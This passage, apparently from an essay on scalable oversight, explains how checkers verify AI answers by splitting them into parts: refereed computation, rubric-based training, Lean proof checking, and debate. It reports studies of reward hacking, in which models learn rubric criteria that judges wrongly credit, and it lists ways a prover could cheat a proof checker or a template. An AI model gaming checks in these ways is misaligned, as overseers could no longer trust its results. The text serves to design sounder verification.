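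Suppose the program takes 1,024 steps. The machine's state after each step is the full contents of its memory and registers. Two servers start from the same state but report different final states. The referee asks both for the state after step 512. If their reports differ, the referee keeps the first half, because the servers agree at its start and disagree at its end. Otherwise, the referee keeps the second half. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after 10 rounds a single step is left. The referee runs that step and sees which server got it wrong. A program with a million steps would need 20 rounds.

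States are often too large to send, so the servers send hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a state, and nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash. For the last step, the referee needs only the parts of memory that the step reads or writes. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), one server supplies those parts, and the referee checks them against the hash that both servers accepted.

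This kind of split leaves no room for a flaw at a boundary. *Dave* (2024), a later protocol of the same type, writes the rule as

Sₜ = step(Sₜ₋₁),

where the referee and the servers agree on the first state and the step function before they start. The state after step 512 is also the state before step 513, with the same hash, so its meaning can't change in between as "price" did in split A of the budget. The servers can't move the boundaries, because the program sets them. The glue claim is true by definition, since a program's output is whatever its steps produce.

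But all of this concerns only the program's output. If the program itself adds a price before tax to a total that should include tax, two honest servers will both report 97,000 and have nothing to dispute. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that their guarantees cover the formalized claim and don't show that it matches what people meant.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to training neural networks. The referee finds the training step where two servers diverge, then the first operation within that step where their results differ, such as a matrix multiplication. Running that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

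Honest servers must also get exactly the same numbers, but different processors often don't, because they add numbers in different orders and this changes the rounding. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which adds about 60% to the computing time for a small Llama model. With at least two servers doing the work, the total computation is still less than ten times that of running the program once, while a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much as a single run. But if every server is dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result.

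### Human judgments inside a fixed computation

A written answer has no step function, because nobody can calculate each sentence from the one before it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) therefore consider tasks that a program can organise but not complete alone. They write the task as a circuit, a fixed network of logical operations, which sometimes needs an outside judgment. In their example, a model drafts a long legal contract, and people judge whether each passage is correct.

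The circuit determines which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses recursive debate, in which a debater chooses the subclaims instead. Chen and colleagues need only one model, which may be dishonest.

In the cryptographic version, the model records every question the circuit generates and a claim about how a person would answer it. It sends a hash of this record, so it can't change the record later. It then proves that the circuit would produce the claimed output from the recorded answers. The checker opens a few random entries and asks a person those questions.

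Checking a few entries is enough only if the task is robust, meaning that the output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers change. To support a false output, the model then has to falsify more than that fraction. If ε is 10%, each random entry has more than a 10% chance of exposing a false answer, so checking 29 entries brings the chance of finding none below 5%, whether there are a thousand judgments or a million. The conference schedule had only the weaker 1/J bound because a single conflict could make it bad.

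Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement when people make the judgments, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single judgment means little. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But this doesn't help much with their own example if every passage has to be correct. Suppose five people judge each of 1,000 passages. To hide one bad passage, the model has to falsify only three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%, and the checker would need thousands of random checks to have a good chance of finding one. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such protocol can work for every computation, because when the output depends on every answer, the checker has to check them all.

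Guan and colleagues replace the cryptography with rewinding. The checker saves the model's state, asks about one entry, then restores the saved state before asking about the next. The model then can't base its answer on earlier questions, unless it can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't restore.

They tested this on robust circuits with up to 67 million calls to a simple image classifier, which stood in for human judgment. The checker made a median of about 76 calls, with at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong output. Checking saved time only on circuits with more than about seven million calls. Checking the largest circuit took an eighth of the time needed to run it directly, not counting a one-time preparation step.

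Zhang and colleagues point out that these protocols treat the human judgments as correct by definition. If a passage is worded so well that people wrongly approve it, their approval does not count as an error. Someone also has to write the circuit, and nobody knows how to do that for most questions that people ask language models.

### A template for the budget

A checker can write down what an answer has to contain even without a circuit. The schedule's requirement list was one such template. Another is a form, which for the budget might look like this:

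| Line | What the model enters | What the checker uses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Total cost, including tax | Payroll |
| Equipment | Price including tax, and the tax rate | Supplier's quotation and current tax rates |
| Software and licences | Price including tax, or "none" | Accounts of a similar project |
| Total | Sum of the lines above | Arithmetic |
| Result | Whether the total is under 100,000 | Arithmetic |

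An honest model that had forgotten the tax would now enter 32,400 for equipment, reach a total of 102,400 and report that the project is over budget. If a model enters 27,000 instead, the checker sees "before tax" on the quotation and rejects the line. The checker also has to know the real tax rate, because the model could enter a lower one.

The form can also expose omissions, such as the missing software licence. The model must either enter the cost or write "none", which would be a false claim in a part the checker examines. A general request to "list every cost" would be weaker, because the checker couldn't tell from the list whether anything was missing.

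But the form works only because its author knew that quotations may exclude tax and that projects often need licences. A weaker checker who didn't know this would probably have written "price of equipment". Even an expert's form has no line for a cost that no earlier project had, such as a new import duty.

A completed form can also look more reliable than it is. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on putting information into JSON, a standard text format with named fields. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

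### Answers that satisfy the rubric

For open-ended answers, the template is often a rubric, a list of grading criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics to train models. Each question comes with weighted criteria, a judge model checks which ones the answer meets, and the reward is based on their combined weight. Training on a known correct answer is the special case where the rubric has one criterion.

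The trained model can't raise its reward by dividing its work into more steps, because the criteria are fixed in advance. It can still learn which criteria are easy to meet, or which ones the judge tends to credit by mistake.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on 19,800 science questions, using automatically generated rubrics. One judge model set the rewards, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers for comparison.

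Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

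The researchers classified 53,447 of these wrong credits. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and a judge accepted an answer with only some of them, much as a checker can miss an error in a step that is too large. In another 35%, a judge gave credit for something the answer didn't say. In the rest, a judge accepted a related but different claim. Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, so simpler criteria might help even with a good judge.

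A better judge couldn't correct problems with the rubric itself. When the three stronger models used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

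Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% rewarded correctness or leaving something out. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't change the balance of criteria to see whether the losses would disappear.

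### Adding up criteria or grouping them

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the aggregation rule. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics and tested it with two sets of criteria from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written criteria. The "coverage" score used criteria written for each conversation. The "appropriateness" score used separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

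Physicians wrote both lists, and the same judge model applied them. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better answer, even when the answering model had no part in writing the template.

When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In another answer, the advice to call emergency services first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

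The researchers could see the incentive without training the model. They edited its answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the reward, because no criterion penalized it.

The researchers then kept the same criteria but changed how the verdicts counted. The table also includes their own method, ProRubric, and a version with a shorter limit on answers.

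| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, each counting only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric rewrites each group of criteria as a short description and adds a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A judge that read the whole list and gave one score did about as well as ProRubric, so a checker can use a fixed list without scoring each line.

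All the trained versions still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The groups' scores were still added together, and longer answers could still earn more. So the aggregation rule seems to explain part of the loss, and gaps in the criteria may explain some of the rest. Adding up criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

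*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding some of the criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same list twice and has a harder time fitting any one list. But if the hidden criteria are chosen at random, meeting the easy ones still earns reward on average. Hiding criteria also doesn't add any that nobody wrote.

### What a required format costs

A template can also make the answer worse by restricting how the model writes. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, comparing free-form answers with answers in JSON and three other formats. When the prompt asked for a format, the six open-weight models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points of accuracy on average. Three newer closed models, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher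 with a format than without.

Software can also enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this usually added a smaller loss, but some losses were large. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points in mathematics when the software enforced XML, another format with labelled fields.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcing a format does no harm under fair conditions. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and would give the correct answer, in a valid format, with probability P. Blocking invalid tokens divides P by Z, the product of the probabilities of a valid next token at each point in that answer. Since Z is at most 1, the correct answer cannot become less likely. In tests on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, enforcement maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same.

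That argument doesn't cover a form that leaves the model no room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gives an extreme example with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on hard mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 34% with a long JSON template, 26 percentage points lower than when it reasoned freely. When it had to submit its answer directly as input to a software function, it wrote no reasoning first and got 10% right.

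A fixed template can also reduce accuracy much more in one model than in another of similar size. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking for JSON without enforcing it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Current frontier models are probably less affected, but a checker can test this by comparing accuracy with and without the template.

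A model loses less accuracy if it answers freely first and then fills in the form. Lee and colleagues found that this recovered most of the loss. In their writing tests, Qwen3-8B lost 13.7 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, and 6.1 when it wrote first and formatted afterwards.

A model that fills in the checker's form and also writes free text gives two versions of the answer. If the checker checks only the form but a reader relies on the text, the model could put a false claim in the text and leave it out of the form. The checker should therefore accept only the claims in the form.

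### Templates drafted by a model

A checker who doesn't know which parts matter can ask a model to draft the template and then approve it. This gives the choice of parts back to the model to the extent that the checker can't notice what the draft leaves out.

Suppose a model drafts the budget form with the line "Equipment: price", and the checker approves it because it looks sensible. The model can then enter 27,000, which will match the quotation. The ambiguity that hid the error in split A is now in the template, where it can hide the same error in every future budget. Reading a draft makes it easier to judge the lines that are there, but finding a missing line takes much of the knowledge that the checker lacked.

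The risk is smaller if another model drafts the template from the question alone, before anyone has an answer. That model can't leave out a line to protect a particular false claim, though it may share the answering model's blind spots. The checker could also collect drafts from several models and keep every distinct line, so that a requirement is missing only if every draft omits it. But the longer template reduces completeness somewhat under "all must pass", because a correct answer has more lines it could fail.

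A checker can also test a draft template before using it. For the budget form, the checker can ask a model to fill it in so that a project known to be over budget passes. If the model succeeds without a false entry, the form needs another line. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes similar tests of model-written rubrics, which use adversarial answers to impossible tasks. Its own method repairs defects in a rubric before training begins, so that the trained model can't exploit them. Adversarial tests reveal only the flaws that the attacking model finds.

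*MetaRubric* (2026) instead keeps the original requirements but revises the rubric during training in response to the answering model's mistakes. Unlike a fixed list, the revised rubric can catch failures that nobody predicted. But the answering model regains some influence over the template, because a flaw it doesn't show during training won't lead to a new criterion.

Letting a model reorganise an existing list is safer. ProRubric uses a model to group the criteria, then confirms that each one belongs to exactly one group. A simple program can do that check, so nobody has to trust the model to keep every criterion. But the model also rewrites each group as a new description, and someone still has to compare the new wording with the old.

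## When the model proposes the split and the checker tests how the parts fit

An answering model can safely choose its own parts if the checker can reliably test whether the answer follows from them. Proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs written in a formal language, give mathematicians such a test. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the prover picks every lemma (a smaller theorem that helps to prove the main one). A small program called the kernel then checks the proof of each lemma and whether the main proof uses it correctly.

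### How Lean tests the glue claim

Lean checks the argument that joins the lemmas like any other part of a proof. The proof of the main theorem refers to lemmas by name, and wherever it uses one, the kernel compares the lemma's exact statement with what that step requires. If they don't fit, the kernel rejects the proof.

Suppose a checker writes the budget claim as a theorem, with the 20% tax on equipment included:

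staff + 1.2 × equipment < 100,000

The payroll and the quotation supply two assumptions, that staff = 70,000 and equipment = 27,000. The model can prove that staff + equipment = 97,000 and that 97,000 < 100,000, and the kernel will accept both lemmas because they are true. But the left side of the theorem is 102,400, so no choice of lemmas can prove it. The same facts passed in split C of the budget only because nobody tested whether they were enough.

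Padding the proof with extra lemmas doesn't help the model either, because the kernel checks every lemma, not just a sample. If the model leaves out a lemma that the main proof needs, the proof fails. Lean can't check the payroll itself, though, so someone still has to compare the two assumptions with the documents.

The kernel can also check chains of reasoning that are far too long for people to check reliably. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a Chinese system that turns published group theory into formal proofs. One of its proofs contains 30,298 declarations, and the longest chain of dependencies has 458 levels. A person who judged each level correctly 99% of the time, and made mistakes independently, would have a 1% chance of getting the whole chain right.

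### What the prover must not control

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check whether that statement is the intended one. A prover that controls more than the lemmas and their proofs can cheat in several ways.

| What the prover changes | How a false answer could pass | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem statement | Drop the factor 1.2 but keep the theorem's name | Compare the statement with the checker's copy |
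| A definition | Keep the statement "cost < 100,000" but define cost without tax | Compare every definition the statement depends on |
| The axioms, which Lean accepts without proof | Add the false claim itself as an axiom | Allow only axioms on a fixed list |
| The checker's files | Run code during compilation that alters the checker's copy | Compile the submission in a sandbox |

The *SafeVerify* tool automates most of these comparisons. The checker writes a target file with the definitions and theorem statements, and puts the placeholder "sorry" wherever the prover should supply something. For every item in the target, the submission must contain an item with the same name, kind and type. Definitions that the target gives in full must also have the same content in the submission. The tool also rechecks the submission with Lean's kernel and allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

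The organisation Lean FRO built a similar tool, *Comparator*, for competitions in which language models write proofs. It also compiles the submission in a sandbox, which limits what the submission's code can change on the checker's machine. Its documentation warns checkers not to compile a submission beforehand, since the submission could alter the trusted file so that it requires a different proof.

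These tools protect less when the checker leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. In an example from the documentation for *Comparator*, the prover must define a statement S and prove that S is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The checker wants S to be either "true" or "false". But the prover can define S as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Every such submission therefore needs another check, possibly by a person.

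If a complete function g calls an unfinished function f, *SafeVerify* treats g as unfinished too and lets the submission change its content. A checker who wrote g in full could easily think that the submission couldn't change it.

The checker also has to trust Lean itself. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (by the security company Trail of Bits, September 2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean appeared to have checked. The bug that allowed it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. *Comparator* can reduce the reliance on one program by running a second kernel, nanoda, so that both kernels would have to accept a false proof for it to pass.

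### A model that chooses the lemmas

Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *ShannonProver*, let language models choose the split for proofs that cryptographic schemes are secure. Their system uses EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for this kind of work. These proofs describe an attack as a game that the attacker tries to win. The prover changes the game in small steps until the attacker's chance of winning is easy to bound, and proves a lemma about each change. In a simple case, the lemmas combine as

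P(win the original game) ≤ P(win the final game) + ε₁ + … + εₙ,

where εᵢ is the most that change i can reduce the attacker's chance. The intermediate games are the model's to choose, and a poor choice can leave a lemma that nobody can prove.

A human expert first writes the scheme, the security definitions, the assumptions and the main theorem. A model called the decomposer then writes the intermediate games and lemmas and hands the harder lemmas to other agents to prove. It can add text only in a marked region of the file and can't change the theorem or the expert's definitions, so it can't make its task easier by weakening the theorem or adding an assumption.

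The decomposer can test the glue claim before the lemmas are proved. It marks each unproved lemma with a placeholder, and EasyCrypt checks whether the main theorem would follow if all the lemmas were true. When an agent fails to prove a lemma, it returns its partial proof and the remaining goals, and the decomposer can restate the lemma, split it or reorganise the argument. At the end, the system recompiles the file from scratch and rejects it if any placeholder remains.

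Ma and colleagues tested the whole process on ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption scheme that helps secure internet traffic. The system built a complete proof in 5 hours for about $420, and the decomposer reworked about 20% of the lemmas after feedback. Experts took an estimated few person-months to produce the original proof. The same decomposer model, Claude Opus 5, took 8 hours when working through its ordinary command-line tool instead, and an older model failed. So the added structure saved time, but a strong model could also find a workable split without it.

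For another scheme, MEE-CBC, the decomposer proposed 33 helper lemmas for three theorems about the scheme's security and correctness. The agents proved all of them, taking between 23 and 41 minutes per theorem. They could rely on an existing library of verified proofs.

A test on a third scheme, CMAC, shows why the whole needs its own check. The agents worked from 333 statements in an earlier human proof instead of choosing the split themselves. By the end, 304 had complete proofs, but the 29 without one included the main security theorem. Scoring by the share of parts that pass would give this result 91%, even though the agents had not finished proving that CMAC is secure.

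The models' mistakes can waste time, but they can't make EasyCrypt accept an invalid proof unless EasyCrypt has a flaw. Ma and colleagues still tell users to review the specification and the theorem statements, because a proof about a formal model of a scheme may miss something that matters in the real software. The theorem can also change during the work. The people who first formalized CMAC found that part of the written proof couldn't be formalized as it stood, and their final theorem gave a looser limit on the attacker's chance of success. If a model could make such a change alone, a user might see a valid proof and not notice that the guarantee had weakened.

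### What people reviewed in the 2026 proofs

Machine-written proofs are now too long for people to read. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. It keeps all the statements in one tree, linked by Lean proofs, so many agents can work on different branches. According to Anthropic's technical report, the final theorem uses 29,511 theorems, and people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics. A team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database, as Martin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safely scaling multi-agent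 teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

A person doesn't need to read those theorems to trust the result. The final statement takes four lines of Lean and uses only whole numbers, powers, addition and comparison. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and ran *Comparator* on it, and the proof passed (*FLT*, Xena blog, 2026). Compiling the code on a machine with 96 processor cores took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's mathematics library.

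Buzzard also describes a gap that a written proof could easily have had. The main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. An earlier formal proof covers the regular primes, a class that includes every odd prime below 37, so the two arguments together cover all the odd primes. A reader of a written proof would have to notice that the main argument needs the earlier one. The theorem in Lean covers every exponent from 3 upwards, so the kernel rejects any proof that leaves some of them out.

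Reusing the intermediate theorems elsewhere takes more care. For *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had one AI agent compare parts of the Lean code with the mathematical papers it follows, and a second agent check the comparison. The final theorem matched the standard statement, but the definitions behind some of the intermediate results differed from those in the papers.

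One example is the word "modular", which describes a property of certain curves and is central to the proof. The main source paper defines it through geometric relations between curves. The Lean definition requires only that two lists of numbers agree at almost all primes. Asher's audit found no mathematical error in either definition, but also no theorem in the code that connects them.

This mismatch doesn't affect Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement doesn't mention modular curves. But a reader who saw a lemma stating that a curve "is modular" might assume that Lean had verified the property in the paper. The kernel doesn't check that a name means what a reader expects. Split A of the budget had a similar problem, because "price" looked the same in both parts.

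For some theorems, even the final statement depends on a large body of definitions. In October 2026, Axiom Math released a complete formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million declarations and 100 milestones. They gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof, so the agents didn't invent the whole split.

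The list contains two familiar kinds of group, sixteen infinite families of a more complex kind and 26 exceptions. To know what the theorem means, a reader has to trust the Lean definitions of all of these. If one definition covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but trivial, and the kernel would still accept it. *Comparator* could confirm that the definitions match a trusted copy, but a person who knows group theory has to judge whether the copy is right.

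The formal work also exposed problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, but Axiom had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record. When a published split has such a problem, a model that follows it has to change it. The kernel can confirm that the new version works, but it can't decide which of two definitions a mathematician meant. FormaTheoria found a conflict between the definitions in two classic sources. Its system stops and hands doubtful items to people.

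A library meant for reuse needs even more of this review, because other people will rely on its definitions and many of its theorems. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a library of about 16 million lines based on a 7,500-page reference work on geometry. Each Lean declaration carries a tag that links it to the original text, which makes comparison easier, but someone still has to compare the two.

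### Annotations from an untrusted author

Computer scientists have used a similar division of work to run programs from untrusted authors. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a method in which the program's author sends a proof of safety with the program. The consumer, who will run the program, sets the safety rules in advance. The author adds annotations to help with the proof, such as a fact that stays true every time a loop repeats. The consumer's own software then reads the code and annotations and works out what the author must prove.

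Suppose a program adds up the n numbers in a list. It starts with i = 0 and, as long as i is less than n, reads the number at position i and increases i by 1. The safety rule forbids reading outside the list, whose positions run from 0 to n − 1. The author annotates the loop with "i ≥ 0". The consumer's program turns this into three conditions:

- the annotation holds at the start, so 0 ≥ 0;
- every read is inside the list, so if i ≥ 0 and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n;
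- the annotation still holds after each round, so if i ≥ 0, then i + 1 ≥ 0.

A false annotation always fails at least one of these conditions. If the author writes "i < 5" for a list of ten numbers, the third condition fails when i is 4. An annotation can also be true but too weak. For example, "i < n + 1" doesn't rule out a negative i, so the author can't prove the second condition.

The author chooses the split by writing the annotations, and the consumer derives the glue claim. Coverage is also safe, because the consumer's program finds every memory access by reading the code, whether or not the author mentions it. The consumer has to trust that program, the proof checker and the safety rules. The proof covers only those rules, so a program that returns the wrong sum could still pass if it never reads outside the list.

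### Steps that cite their premises

A written answer has no exact rule that a program could use to derive the conditions, but a checker can get part of the benefit by requiring every step to cite the statements it depends on. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling and colleagues (2023) ask a model to number its premises and steps and to cite the relevant numbers in each new step. A language model then checks each step using only the statements it cites. When the checking model saw a whole chain of reasoning at once, it tended to approve even chains that contained a mistake.

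In the budget, the answer might contain these lines:

1. Staff cost 70,000.
2. The supplier quotes a price of 27,000 for equipment.
3. The project costs 97,000 including tax (from 1 and 2).

A checker who sees only these three lines has to decide whether the third follows from the first two. Neither of those mentions tax, so a careful checker will reject the third. The flaw was at a boundary in split A, but now it is inside a step that someone checks.

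The model can choose which premises each step cites with little risk to soundness. If it leaves out a premise that a step needs, the step becomes harder to approve. If it cites too many, the checker has more to read. The larger danger is that the checker supplies a missing premise from its own knowledge without noticing, for example by assuming that prices normally include tax. Each cited premise also needs its own check, since a step can follow from a false premise.

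A separate model can add the citations afterwards. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* and found that even openly available models identified 90% of the premises a step needed. Checking each step against its premises then raised accuracy at identifying errors by 6 to 16 percentage points. The missed premises would mostly lead a strict checker to reject good steps, so this method may reduce completeness more than soundness. These figures come from mathematics, where a step usually depends on a few earlier statements. In a policy report, a sentence may depend on background knowledge that no earlier sentence mentions.

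When a system writes an answer in several stages, software can record which texts went into each intermediate text instead of asking a model. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses these records to check claims in the final answer. For each claim, it looks for evidence in the texts used to write the answer, then in the inputs to those texts, and so on back to the source documents. If a claim has support in an intermediate text but not in the sources, the record shows roughly where the error came in.

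Software numbers every sentence in advance. The model that selects evidence returns the numbers of the relevant sentences and a summary of what they contain. The software discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the model can't present an invented sentence as a quotation. But a model still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and for intermediate texts it reads the summary instead of the sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about the news. On both sets, the method detected unsupported claims better than the methods they compared it with.

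Metropolitansky and Larson's example of a claim that needs several inputs also shows how hard the last judgement can be. An answer claims that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One input mentions one purchase, a second mentions the other, and a third describes the company's purchases that year as focused on healthcare. They count the claim as supported by all three inputs together, though not by any one alone. A stricter checker would also require evidence that neither purchase was an exception to that focus. People can reasonably disagree about whether to require this, but they would have to decide in order to check the claim with a proof assistant.

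### Translating the steps into logic

A program can test the glue claim exactly if a model first translates the answer into formal logic, as in *VeriCoT* (Feng and colleagues, 2025). A language model turns each step of the answer into a logical formula, and a solver (a program that tests logical consequence) checks whether the formula follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the model looks for a further premise in the source documents or in common knowledge. The step passes if the formula follows once that premise is added and the premise has adequate support.

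In the budget, the solver can't get from the quoted price to a total with tax unless the model adds a premise such as "the quoted price includes tax". That premise is the missing part c₅ from the first budget example, and a person with the quotation can see that it is false. So the method can expose an unstated assumption, even one the checker would never have thought to ask about.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on logic puzzles, legal questions and biomedical questions, and found that answers whose reasoning passed were more likely to be correct. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about answers written to exploit the translation.

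The translation can also hide the error. If the model uses the same symbol, "price", for the price before and after tax, the solver cannot distinguish the two and accepts the false total with a valid derivation. The flaw from split A has moved from the answer into the translation, and the solver's approval makes the answer look more trustworthy.

An answering model that translates its own answer could choose its symbols to achieve this. A separate translator would remove that opportunity, though it could still misread an ambiguous sentence. The checker could also have two models translate the answer independently, then compare their formulas. In the budget, one might write "price before tax" where the other writes "price", and a person would know which word to look up. But if the sentence misleads both translators in the same way, their formulas will agree and the comparison won't reveal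 the error.

Asher's comparison of the two definitions of "modular" shows that even careful translations of mathematics can change what a term covers. Mathematicians have precise definitions to compare, but words such as "affordable" or "safe" in an ordinary report often have no agreed definition, so the translator has to choose one. A proof based on that choice may then answer a different question from the one the reader asked.

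### Stated reasons for each division

Safety engineers keep the argument in ordinary language but require its author to write down the glue claim, which Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, calls a side-claim. An engineer who divides a claim about a system into claims about its components needs a side-claim that the components' properties together imply the system's property. The side-claim can easily be false. For example, two brakes may each work well alone but share a power supply, so that one fault disables both.

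Different divisions need different side-claims. An argument that goes through a system's operation phase by phase also has to cover the transitions between phases. For the budget, a side-claim could be "staff and equipment are the only costs, and both figures include tax". A reviewer can look for evidence against each half, such as a licence fee in the accounts of a similar project or the words "before tax" on the quotation.

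The method also asks reviewers to record specific doubts about a step and resolve them before accepting the argument. This lets people other than the author challenge how the author divided the argument. In the Ought experiment, the opposing expert could only quote. With this method, the expert could have recorded the objection directly: "No subclaim connects the reviewer's excitement with the film's politics."

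Even a written side-claim needs support, because its author may be wrong or dishonest. For example, the claim that a list of hazards is complete may need a long argument. That argument will contain more divisions, which need side-claims too. In a proof assistant, this process ends at rules the kernel can apply, while in an assurance case it ends when reviewers agree that a claim is well enough supported.

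### When the glue claim is as hard as the answer

Splitting an answer can move the difficulty into the glue claim without reducing it. For example, a model might support the claim that a bridge design is safe with two parts, that the bridge is 80 metres long and that its deck is made of steel. A checker can confirm both in a minute. But the glue claim, that a bridge with these two features is safe, is almost as hard to check as the original claim. At the other extreme, a single part could repeat the whole answer. The glue claim would then be trivial, but the part would be as hard to check as the answer itself.

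A useful split must make every part and the glue claim easier to judge than the answer. In Lean, a prover can keep dividing a hard step until the kernel can check every piece, as Claude did with 29,511 theorems. The prover may fail to find such a division, but the kernel won't accept a proof with a missing step. A person who finds a glue claim too hard to judge can ask for a finer split, but the splitting may never reach questions they can answer.

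People may judge the glue claim badly even when it is written down. Ought had judges assess it by asking how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Under one reasonable choice of settings, 9 of the 25 false claims passed, and in eight of those the judges hadn't noticed that key evidence was missing. The judges had no training in logic software and no list of typical gaps, so a well-supported reviewer might do much better.

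A checker can measure how often its test fails before relying on it. It could take answers that experts have verified, remove one necessary premise from some of them, and record how often the test detects that the remaining parts no longer support the conclusion. Removing premises at random would measure only the average failure rate, so a model should also choose removals it expects the checker to miss.

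## When an opposing model challenges the split

A checker who can't reliably tell whether the parts support the answer can have a second model look for gaps. In recursive debate, the answering model splits its claim into subclaims and an opponent picks one to dispute. The answering model then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until the disputed part is small enough for a judge to settle.

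### Narrowing a dispute

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a long software change. A reviewing model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

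This method can cover a huge argument while the judge decides only one small claim. With ten subclaims per round, six rounds narrow a million small claims to one. When servers report different results for a computation, the dispute can be narrowed in much the same way, except that the program fixes the steps, whereas the answering model chooses them in debate.

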